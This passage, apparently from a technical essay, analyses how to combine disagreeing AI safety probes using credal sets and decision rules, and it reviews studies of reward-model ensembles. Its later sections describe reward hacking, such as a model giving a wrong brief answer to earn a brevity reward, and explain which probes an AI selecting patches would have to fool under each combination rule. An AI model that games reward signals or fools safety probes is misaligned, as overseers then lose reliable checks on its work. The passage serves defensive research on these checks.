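| Action | Under A | Under B | Under C | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −4.5 | 89 | 12 | 89 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
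| Escalate | −1.5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Now the rule favours holding back, although the patch hasn't changed. A weighted average would lead to the same action with either table, because the subtraction shifts all three actions equally under each candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had this problem with their robot. If one option is defined as zero, a worst-case planner always chooses it unless an alternative is better under every reward function. They tried three reference points: staying at the start, behaving as in training, and the range of possible routes. Behaving as in training worked best, though they expect the right choice to vary. Using the best action under each candidate as the reference point gives a different rule, called minimax regret.

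Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount relative to withholding it. Suppose deploying a patch has a 0.10 probability of causing harm. If keeping the old version has a 0.05 probability of causing harm, deploying the patch roughly doubles the odds, and a strict guardrail would block it. If keeping the old version has a 0.20 probability, deploying the patch lowers the odds, and the guardrail would allow it. The comparison requires a second estimate, the probability of harm from doing nothing, and the candidates may disagree on that too.

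## Reporting a range of probabilities

The people who run the probes do not always make the decision. A software vendor may check a patch with them and then leave each customer to decide whether to install it. An outage might delay one customer by an hour and cost another a lot of money, so the vendor can't use one loss table for all of them. It can instead report the range of the candidates' probabilities, which for this patch is 0.10 to 0.95.

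### What the range contains

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. Here the members are A, B and C. A claim's lower probability is the smallest probability any member gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The lower probability of a claim and the upper probability of its opposite add up to 1, so a range of 0.10 to 0.95 for "safe" means a range of 0.05 to 0.90 for "unsafe".

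Many authors also put every weighted average of the members into the set. This doesn't change the range, because an average can't fall below the lowest number that goes into it or above the highest. The range therefore includes every average the company could have reached, whatever weights it used.

For a single claim, the two bounds describe this filled-in set completely, but for several claims they don't. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, point out that different credal sets can have the same bounds. For example, A scores the two patches at 0.99 and 0.01 and B scores them the other way round, so each patch has a range of 0.01 to 0.99. The ranges alone allow both patches to be almost certainly safe. Yet if the patches are independent under each candidate, A and B both give a probability of 0.98 that exactly one is safe. Customers deciding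 about several patches together need each candidate's probabilities as well as the ranges.

Even a single candidate can produce a range. If A gives each of two patches a 0.95 probability of being safe, but nobody knows whether their failures are linked, the probability that both are safe lies between 0.90 (the failures never coincide) and 0.95 (they always do). For ten such patches, the range is 0.50 to 0.95.

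### A credence or a record of disagreement

Isaac Levi, who helped develop the theory of credal sets, distinguished two reasons for stating a range. A person may have an exact degree of belief but be unable to report it exactly, or the evidence may not justify any exact degree of belief, in which case the belief itself is indeterminate. A range from probes may simply record what three classifiers returned, which fits neither case.

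The company can treat 0.10 to 0.95 as its own credence if it considers each candidate's probability a reasonable one to hold, has no good grounds for weighting the candidates, and doubts that any serious candidate it left out would give a probability outside the range. The first condition requires calibrated probes. If the company accepts the moderate weights, its credence is 0.665, and the range only describes how much the candidates disagree.

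Levi thought that one person could be torn between opinions just as a committee can, and that an average would misrepresent both. Suppose one candidate gives each of two patches a 1/3 probability of being safe, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the patches as independent. The equal average gives each patch 1/2, but it gives "both are safe" 5/18 rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. So the average links the patches although neither candidate does. Someone who favours averaging could reply that the link is real, because learning that one patch is safe is evidence for the more optimistic candidate.

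Another argument for imprecise credences concerns the amount of evidence. Someone who has watched a coin land heads on about half of 100 tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both give heads a probability of 0.5. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a single number can't show how these beliefs differ. With credal sets, the first person's credence is 0.5 and the second's is the range from 0 to 1.

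But a range can also be wide because the evidence conflicts, even when there is plenty of it, as when one reliable witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one says that it favours tails. Likewise, A and B may disagree even though each was trained on thousands of labels.

More data usually narrow a range that comes from a choice of priors. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) illustrate using a range of priors with a coin that lands heads on 3 of 10 tosses. Suppose the priors put the share of heads anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and each carries as much weight as four tosses. After the 10 tosses, the estimates run from 0.29 to 0.43. After 30 heads in 100 tosses, they would run from 0.30 to 0.32. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use this approach to bound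 the probability that a language model will complete a given number of tasks without failing.

Trusted labels on which A and B agree don't narrow the range for the new patch in this way, because both candidates stay on the list.

### Choosing an action from a range

Over the range from 0.10 to 0.95, the expected loss runs from 5 to 90 for deploying and from 1 to 9.5 for holding back, and stays at 8 for escalating. Each action is best somewhere in the range, so the range alone doesn't determine what to do.

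The worst-case rule would choose escalation. Other rules only discard bad options and leave the choice among the rest to the user. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, describe three of them, which in terms of losses are:

- *Interval dominance* discards an action if even its smallest expected loss is greater than another action's greatest expected loss.
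- *Maximality* discards an action if one particular alternative has a smaller expected loss under every distribution in the set.
- *E-admissibility*, Levi's rule, discards an action unless it is best under at least one distribution in the set.

All three rules keep all three actions for the patch, but small changes to the table show how the rules differ. Suppose the company could also hold the patch back and file a report, which always loses 0.5 more than holding it back without a report. This option's expected loss ranges from 1.5 to 10. Interval dominance keeps it because its range overlaps with the others. Maximality discards it because holding the patch back without a report is always better.

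Suppose that escalating loses 9.3 instead of 8. Holding back is then better than escalating if the probability of "safe" is below 0.93, and deploying is better if it is above 0.907. Neither is better than escalating throughout the range, so maximality permits escalation. But at least one of them is better at every probability, so E-admissibility rules it out. The worst-case rule would still choose escalation, even though it isn't best at any probability in the range, because holding back can have an expected loss of 9.5. A company willing to choose at random could lower its expected loss to 9.09 at every probability by holding back with probability 10/11 and deploying otherwise.

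The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, always ranks the actions. It gives a weight h to an action's greatest expected loss and 1 − h to its smallest. With the original loss table, the scores are:

- deploy: 5 + 85h
- hold back: 1 + 8.5h
- escalate: 8

Deploying scores worse than holding back for every h. Holding back is best until h reaches 7/8.5, or about 0.82, and escalation is best above that. At h = 1 the rule becomes the worst-case rule.

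Evidence about the patch can't determine what h should be, because h expresses only how cautious the company wants to be. The rule also uses different probabilities for different actions, and C's probability has no effect. At h = 0.8, the rule evaluates holding back as if the patch were safe with probability 0.78 and deploying as if that probability were 0.27.

### Should credences be sharp?

Some philosophers deny that a rational person's credence could be a range. Their main argument is that people who act on ranges can make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off. The company should care about this even if it has no interest in the nature of belief.

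Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) starts with a case that seems to favour ranges. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no statistics or obvious symmetries from which to work out how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Levi held that an exact number can be arbitrary in such cases, and the statistician Peter Walley that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little information. Joyce holds that the right response to unspecific evidence is the whole spread of credences that the evidence does not exclude. On all three views, even a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would have no exact number.

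Elga then offers two bets on a claim, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 either way. If the claim has probability p, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p and the second 25p − 10. A person with an exact credence will take the first bet if p is below 0.60 and the second if p is above 0.40, so they will always take at least one.

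Someone whose credence runs from 0.10 to 0.80 may refuse both bets. The expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50 for the first bet and from −$7.50 to $10 for the second, and many rules for ranges allow a person to turn down a bet whose expected value could be negative or positive. But taking both bets guarantees $5, so Elga considers it irrational to refuse both, whatever one thinks of the claim.

The same problem can arise with the company's loss table. Suppose the company receives two rival patches and knows that exactly one is safe. The first has a range of 0.10 to 0.95, so the second has a range of 0.05 to 0.90. If the company applies the worst-case rule to each patch separately, it sends both to reviewers and loses 16. Holding both back would lose 10, whichever patch is safe.

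Elga considers several ways to save ranges and rejects them all:

- *Use the midpoint.* A range of 0.10 to 0.80 would make a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true worth exactly $45. But if the evidence can justify an exact price, there is little reason to object to an exact credence.
- *Narrow the range after each choice.* Refusing the first bet would shrink the range to 0.60 to 0.80, so that the person would then accept the second. By the same logic, putting on a rain poncho should make people more confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
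- *Judge plans or sequences.* Refusing the first bet would oblige the person to accept the second. But somebody who was offered only the second bet could refuse it, and for a person who cares only about money, the second bet is the same in both cases.

Levi had already accepted that his theory can permit such refusals, because he saw no obligation to use the same distribution in two separate choices. Others dispute Elga's claim that every rule fails: Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that one kind of rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged this, but the philosophers Bradley and Steele object that the rule gives odd advice in other problems. They think permitting both refusals can be legitimate.

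Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are a kind of vagueness. One way to develop this idea is to treat each distribution in the set as an acceptable way to make a vague belief exact. Each would lead a person to accept at least one of Elga's two bets, so refusing both would be wrong under all of them.

Elga's argument is a good reason not to apply a rule for ranges to one claim at a time, but it does not require the company to invent weights. Suppose the company considers the two rival patches together. Holding both back loses 10 under every candidate and escalating both loses 16, so maximality rules out escalating both, and the worst-case rule selects holding both back. This works only if the company knows which decisions are coming. If the second patch arrives unexpectedly after the company has paid for a review of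 the first, the company can no longer choose to hold both back.

### When evidence widens the range

Learning something can widen a range, an effect philosophers and statisticians call dilation. Suppose someone who knows whether the patch is safe tosses a fair coin out of sight. Every candidate gives heads a probability of 0.5. The person then announces "match" if the coin landed heads and the patch is safe, or tails and the patch is unsafe, and "no match" otherwise.

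Under A, "heads and safe" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and "tails and unsafe" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. A match therefore has a probability of 0.5, and the probability of heads given a match is 0.475/0.5 = 0.95. The same calculation for the other candidates gives:

| Candidate | Heads, before the announcement | Heads, after "match" | Heads, after "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|
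| A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The probability of heads starts at exactly 0.5 and becomes a range, either 0.10 to 0.95 or 0.05 to 0.90. The philosopher Roger White considers this a serious flaw. He argues that if people know their credence will be wide whatever they hear, it should be wide already.

Defenders of ranges reply that each candidate behaves properly. A's two possible results, 0.95 and 0.05, are equally likely and average 0.5. The two announcements also lead to different credal sets, since A gives heads the highest probability after "match" and the lowest after "no match". Looking only at the bounds makes the problem seem worse than it is.

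Dilation can still lead to worse choices. Suppose a bet wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before the announcement, its expected value is $2.50 under every candidate. Afterwards, its lowest expected value is −$7.50 or −$8.75. A person who follows the worst-case rule would accept the bet before the announcement and decline it afterwards, whatever was announced, and might even pay to avoid hearing the announcement. For people with exact credences, free information never lowers the expected value of their choices.

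Dilation can happen without secret coin tosses. Suppose A and B both give a claim 0.5 before a test. Under A, a pass is nine-to-one evidence for the claim and a fail is nine-to-one evidence against it. Under B, the reverse holds. The range after the test is then 0.1 to 0.9, whether the result is a pass or a fail.

No test of the claim can narrow a range of 0 to 1, because under Bayes' rule a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1 never changes. A range of 0.001 to 0.999 can still narrow. For example, a result that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the lower end to 0.09. Isotonic regression can produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 from small samples, and the fact that later evidence can't change them is another reason to distrust them.

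### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

Adding a candidate to the list can widen a range but never narrow it. With the pessimistic candidate D included, the range for the patch becomes 0.01 to 0.95, which is so wide that a customer learns little from the probes.

The range also omits the weights. It is 0.10 to 0.95 whether B has a weight of 0.3 or 0.02, so customers can't tell whether the lower end comes from a plausible candidate or a very unlikely one. For the same reason, new evidence about the candidates may not change the range. The label on an earlier disputed patch that lowered the moderate average from 0.665 to 0.25 would leave the range the same.

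Narrow ranges can be more dangerous, because they look reassuring. Suppose three candidates give probabilities of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96 that a patch is safe. Deploying is the best action throughout that range, with an expected loss of at most 7. If all three share an error and only 80% of such patches are safe, the expected loss from deploying is 20.

The company can check its ranges much as it checks calibration. It groups past claims that had similar ranges and finds what fraction of each group was true. This fraction should lie between the group's average lower and upper probabilities. A method that always reports a range of 0 to 1 would pass, so the company should also look at how wide the ranges are.

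### Adding confidence levels to ranges

One repair is to report several ranges, each inside the next. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 giving each distribution in the set a degree of reliability. As Elga describes their rule, people ignore the distributions that are not reliable enough and apply the worst-case rule to the rest. The remaining distributions resemble the plausible set, but are selected by reliability instead of posterior weight.

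Suppose the company considers A the most reliable candidate, C the next and B the least:

| Candidates included | Range | Choice under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 only | Deploy |
| A and C | 0.80 to 0.95 | Escalate |
| A, C and B | 0.10 to 0.95 | Escalate |

Customers can now see that the low end depends entirely on the least reliable candidate, and that escalation doesn't depend on B, because adding C is enough to justify it. The company only needs to rank the candidates, which is easier than giving them exact weights. But labels on which the candidates agree can't determine the ranking either, so the company would have to use something else, such as how many kinds of data each probe has been tested on.

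The user still has to decide how much reliability is enough. Brian Hill, who works on decisions under uncertainty, has proposed that the importance of the decision should determine this, with more of the candidates considered when the decision is more important. If every loss in the table were 100 times as large, averaging and the ordinary worst-case rule would still lead to the same action, but Hill's approach could move the company from the first row to the last.

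Conformal prediction gets its confidence levels from labelled data instead. It measures how unusual each possible answer would be compared with the correct answers in past cases. Suppose the company has 99 labelled patches not used for training, and in 4 of them the correct answer was at least as unusual as "unsafe" would be for the new patch. The p-value of "unsafe" is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The method keeps the answers whose p-values are above a chosen error level. If the new patch comes from the same source as the labelled ones, a 5% error level means at most a 5% chance of leaving out the correct answer.

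*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answers kept at all the error levels together define one credal set, once the p-value of the most plausible answer is raised to 1. In the example, the upper probability of "unsafe" is 0.05, so the range for "safe" is 0.95 to 1. For a yes-or-no claim, such a range always reaches 0 or 1, so it can't represent a well-supported probability of 0.5. The guarantee is also an average over many patches, and it no longer holds if the new patches are harder to judge than the labelled ones.

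### Why no single score rewards honest ranges

A strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report their true credence. Under squared error, someone whose credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, discuss several theorems showing that no fixed rule that gives a single number as its score can do the same for ranges.

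Two simple rules show why a range is hard to score. If the company averages the squared errors at the range's two ends, the penalty for reporting 0.10 to 0.95 is 0.406 if the claim is true and 0.456 if it is false. The penalties for the midpoint, 0.525, are only 0.226 and 0.276, so a forecaster would do better to report the midpoint in either case. If the company instead counts only the end closer to the truth, the penalties for the range fall to 0.0025 and 0.01. But a report of 0 to 1 then has no penalty in either case, so every forecaster would do best to report that.

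This problem arises with any continuous score that gives people with exact credences no reason to report a range. Such a score gives each report one penalty if the claim is true and another if it is false. For every range, some single probability has penalties that are no higher in either case, so people with imprecise credences lose nothing by reporting that probability instead.

Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster with an imprecise credence often can't say which of two reports has the better expected score, because the answer differs across the distributions in the credal set. If the user announces how they will combine the distributions, for example by averaging or by taking the worst case, the forecaster can use the same rule to compare the reports.

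But if the user announces a single method, the forecaster can ignore everything that method ignores. If the user takes midpoints, for example, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.7 are equally good reports. Singh and colleagues instead have the user announce only the probability of using each of several methods, then choose one at random for scoring, so the forecaster needs one report that serves for all of them. They prove that a score of this kind can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts.

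The company has a similar problem when it compares methods of producing ranges, even though probes don't try to improve their scores. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) uses a practical measure that adds a credal set's distance from the correct answer to its size, with an adjustable weight on size. Lower scores are better. In a simplified version for a patch that proves safe, the range 0.10 to 0.95 is 0.05 from the truth and 0.85 wide, while the moderate average is 0.335 from the truth and has no width. The range scores 0.22 and beats the average if width has a weight of 0.2, but scores 0.475 and loses if the weight is 0.5. The company would have to choose the weight before seeing the results, based on how useful it finds narrow ranges.

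### Experiments with credal language models

Manchingal and colleagues tested probability ranges on three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained five adapters for each model, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. The adapters differed in size, learning rate and training sample, so each produced somewhat different probabilities for the possible answers. For each answer, they took the smallest and largest of the five probabilities as its lower and upper probability.

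The researchers then applied interval dominance. The model commits to an answer if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it presents all the answers that have not been ruled out. For a yes-or-no claim, this requires the adapters to agree. The upper probability of "false" is 1 minus the lower probability of "true", so the model commits to "true" only if every adapter gives it more than 0.5. The results therefore also test abstaining when candidates disagree.

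On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. When the researchers replaced the supporting fact with a wrong one, the commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. The effect was larger on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a text, where replacing the text reduced the rate from 31–48% to 4–8%.

Averaging the same adapters allows a direct comparison, which the table gives for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy is measured on the 80% of questions on which each method was most confident. AUROC measures how well each method distinguished questions with replaced material from intact ones. For the average, the table shows the better of two scores, one from the entropy of the averaged probabilities and one from mutual information, which measures conflict among the adapters.

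| Questions | Accuracy, range | Accuracy, average | AUROC, range | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.850 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.854 |
| TriviaQA with a text | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.882 | 0.723 |
| TriviaQA without a text | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.699 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.781 | 0.767 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.783 | 0.742 |

The range hardly improves accuracy, with differences of at most one percentage point. Its clearest advantage is in detecting a replaced text on TriviaQA, though this depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, mutual information detected replaced texts better than the range did.

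Manchingal and colleagues also found that the ranges contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups of multiple-choice answers. Most of the failures were in the groups with the most confident answers. More adapters would widen the ranges but could not remove errors that come from the shared underlying model. Truth probes that read the same model's activations have the same weakness.

Agreement among the adapters does not mean that a request is harmless. In one test, Gemma committed to an answer on 97.2% of harmful requests, compared with 38.4% of harmless ones, because safety training had taught all five adapters to refuse harmful requests, appropriately, in the same way.

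### How people and models interpret uncertainty

Experiments with bets suggest that many people treat a range cautiously. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue explains both choices, since the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. The worst-case rule explains both, because the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, but 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

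People differ in this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later experiments in which the pattern was less common than researchers had assumed. Another explanation is that people suspect a trick, because in ordinary life someone who offers a bet on unknown odds often knows more than they do. Customers might also suspect a vendor who reports a range of 0.10 to 0.95. Two customers with identical loss tables could act differently on that range, although both would hold the patch back if the vendor reported 0.665.

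Vendors might replace the numbers with words such as "likely", especially if a language model writes the report. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models mostly rank such words in the same order as people do, but attach inflated probabilities to them. Using larger models or asking for an explanation did not reliably correct this. Models can also state lower and upper probabilities directly, as Yang and colleagues (2026) studied. Unlike a range across probes, that range is part of what the model writes, and people build truth probes because they can't always trust what a model writes.

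## Combining scores that an AI is optimising against

So far, the patches have not depended on the probes. But an AI might write many patches and submit the one with the highest combined score, or a developer might train it to write patches that score well. Both processes favour safe patches, but also patches whose safety the probes overestimate.

Suppose A gives a score above 0.95 to one unsafe patch in 1,000. If the company checks a single unsafe patch, the patch has a 0.1% chance of scoring that high. If an AI writes 1,000 unsafe patches and A's errors on them are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one scores that high, and the AI will submit that one. A can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary patches but badly wrong about patches an AI has selected for their high scores.

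The combination rule determines which probes the AI has to fool. The company deploys if the combined probability is above 0.92. Under the steep weights, the AI only has to fool A, because 0.95 from A and 0 from both B and C still give an average of 0.9215. Under equal weights, each probe must give more than 0.76, even if the other two give 1. Under the worst-case rule, every probe must give more than 0.92.

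Most direct comparisons of these rules come from work on reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. Developers usually train them on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use them in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

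### Means, minima and variance penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a substitute for human judgement, which let them measure the "true" quality of every answer. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences. The five differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then optimised the answers of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against three combinations of the five scores:

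- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus a variance penalty, which is the variance of the five scores multiplied by a chosen weight

In best-of-n sampling, the researchers let n go up to 12,500. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with accurate preferences and about 75% with noisy ones. But with noisy preferences, quality started to fall under the mean as n grew, which did not happen under the other two rules.

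In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 for departing from the original behaviour prevented it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight 20 times as large, which lowered quality.

The table shows how often each rule's answers beat those from single reward models when the preferences were noisy:

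| Test | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, reward models with 44 million parameters | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward models with 7 million parameters | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |

The rules for combining scores performed almost equally well in the first test. In the second, the cautious rules did better than a single reward model, but the mean had almost no advantage over it.

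When scores are averaged, one member that badly overrates an answer can raise the combined score. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a model that maximises the mean quickly finds answers that some members overrate but others don't. Coste and colleagues saw this disagreement in the variance of the five scores. With noisy preferences, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training against the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty.

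### Errors that every member shares

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble helps only if at least one member does not overrate the answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and found errors that every member made.

They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to get 25 reward models of each size. Accuracy on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points across each set of 25. Yet on two of the three tasks, a pair of reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Truth probes similarly pass the same checks and still disagree.

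Ensembles of five reward models helped, especially when the members had different pretraining. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen by the mean score of five models with different pretraining beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse, although the minimum was slightly ahead with smaller reward models on the Reddit task.

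Reinforcement learning then exposed the shared errors. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant answers in the human preference data, but roughly 50% of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. A model trained to write factually accurate summaries learned to write short ones with few numbers. All five members rewarded these changes, so taking the minimum would not have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the members' training data, where they all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

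The researchers also needed an independent judge to see the full damage. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences rated the results more favourably than PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences. A company that checks its AI with one more probe trained on the same labels could be misled in the same way.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why small errors matter so much under strong optimisation. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/penalty weight) and rescales the results to sum to one. The penalty weight sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original behaviour. A score that is too high by 0.5 inflates the answer's probability, relative to correctly scored answers, by a factor of about 1.6 when the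 penalty weight is 1 and 148 when it is 0.1.

Averaging n reward models provably shrinks the loss of quality from optimising against them at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many models roughly halves it. The proof assumes that the models are independent draws whose errors average out to zero for every answer. That is plausible for errors caused by random seeds, but false for a bias that the models share, such as a preference for lists.

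### Penalising uncertain answers and requiring agreement

Disagreement between reward models can also determine how far training may move the language model. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, but the models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. The researchers therefore applied a larger penalty for raising the probability of an answer when its score was uncertain. In a simulation with three possible answers, ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of producing a model worse than the starting one, and taking the variance into account reduced this to 0.15%.

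They also prove that their method is never more likely than the ordinary one to produce a model worse than the starting model, provided the errors are independent and centred on the true reward. Like the proof about averaging, this one does not cover an error that all the reward models share. In experiments, they trained 80 language models with each method for several combinations of language model and reward model, and the variance-aware method gave more consistent results.

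In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use a form of the minimum without separate reward models. They divide the preference data into parts and train one copy of the language model on each. To answer a question, they draw an answer from one copy and accept it with a probability that depends on the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it. Answers that only one copy is likely to produce are therefore rarely accepted.

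The researchers tested a faster approximation that combines the copies one token at a time. Its answers beat those of the starting model 76.1% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other cautious methods. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Two or three copies were enough, and adding more made the results worse for two of the models because each copy then had less data.

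If the copies disagree strongly, the sampler may reject many answers before it accepts one. Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could reply "I do not know" after a set number of rejections. It would then be abstaining because no answer was likely under all the copies.

### When the scores measure different things

The reward models in an ensemble usually all have the same target. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used scores with different targets, which is closer to the situation of a company whose probes may track truth, human opinion or something else.

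In one example, the researchers gave a small Qwen model one reward for solving mathematics problems correctly and another for answering briefly. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the model trained on the sum of both rewards answered just "1", but the correct answer is 4. It had learned to collect the brevity reward and give up on the correctness reward, which was harder to earn.

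Suppose a short guess always earns 1 point for brevity, while a full solution earns 1 point for correctness 90% of the time and never counts as brief. The guess then averages 1 point and the solution 0.9. Li and colleagues prove that under an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the model always ends up guessing, even if it began by mostly writing full solutions. The proof covers any rule that treats the two scores alike and gives credit for satisfying only one. It does not cover taking the minimum, which gives no such credit. But a model that rarely satisfies both scores at once has little to learn from the minimum.

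Their remedy is to choose one score as the anchor and give credit for the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With a brevity reward, this let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solve 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the scores were added. To find the anchor, they briefly train the model on each score alone and pick the one that changes its behaviour least, which was correctness in every setting they tried. But this test finds the score that is hardest to exploit, and a probe for human opinion could be as hard to exploit as a probe for truth.

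### A formula that runs from the mean to the minimum

The mean and the minimum are the two ends of one family of rules, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed. Imagine an opponent who can change the weights on the ensemble's members to make an answer look as bad as possible, but has to pay for every change. If the original weights are wₖ and the opponent chooses qₖ, the combined score is the smallest possible value of

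(the sum of qₖrₖ) + β × (the sum of qₖ log(qₖ/wₖ))

The first sum is the average score under the new weights. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far they are from the old ones, and β (beta) sets its price. Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights still summing to one, shows that the opponent's best choice makes qₖ proportional to wₖe^(−rₖ/β). Low scores therefore gain weight. Substituting this choice back into the expression gives

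combined score = −β log(w₁e^(−r₁/β) + w₂e^(−r₂/β) + …)

With equal starting weights, the score is minus β times the log of the average of e^(−r/β). When β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them nearly equal, so the score is close to the ordinary mean. When β is close to zero, the opponent can move all the weight to the lowest member with almost no penalty, so the score is close to the minimum.

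For the patch, the scores are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.80. The moderate weights give these results:

| β | Opponent's weight on B | Combined score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.30 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.589 | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.332 | 0.315 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.220 | −0.035 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0.10 | No lower limit |

Unlike the minimum, the formula depends on how plausible B is. At β = 0.2, the steep weights give a score of 0.775 instead of 0.332, because the opponent incurs a much larger penalty for moving weight onto a candidate that started with only 0.02.

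The last column is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used, with its weight set to 1/(2β). It is the start of a series expansion of the formula, and it is exact if the possible scores follow a bell curve. A bell curve has no lowest value, so a large enough penalty can push the result below any number, even though three probes always have a lowest score. For the patch, the variance is 0.14, and the penalty takes the result below B's 0.10 when β is less than about 0.12. The full formula never goes below the lowest score, because no choice of weights makes the average lower than that, and the term added for the opponent's choice of weights is never negative.

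The variance counts scores above the mean as well as those below it. Suppose five reward models all give an answer a score of 1. If one of those scores rises to 11, the mean rises to 3 and the variance to 16. Subtracting half the variance from the mean then gives a combined score of −5, down from 1, even though no individual score has fallen.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because a few members are too few to estimate the later terms of the series. With five members, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

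They suggest using the same β as the penalty weight for leaving the original behaviour, so that the combined score becomes more cautious when training gives the AI more freedom. They chose this for simplicity and note that the two values could differ. A company that only judges finished patches has no such penalty, so it would have to choose β itself.

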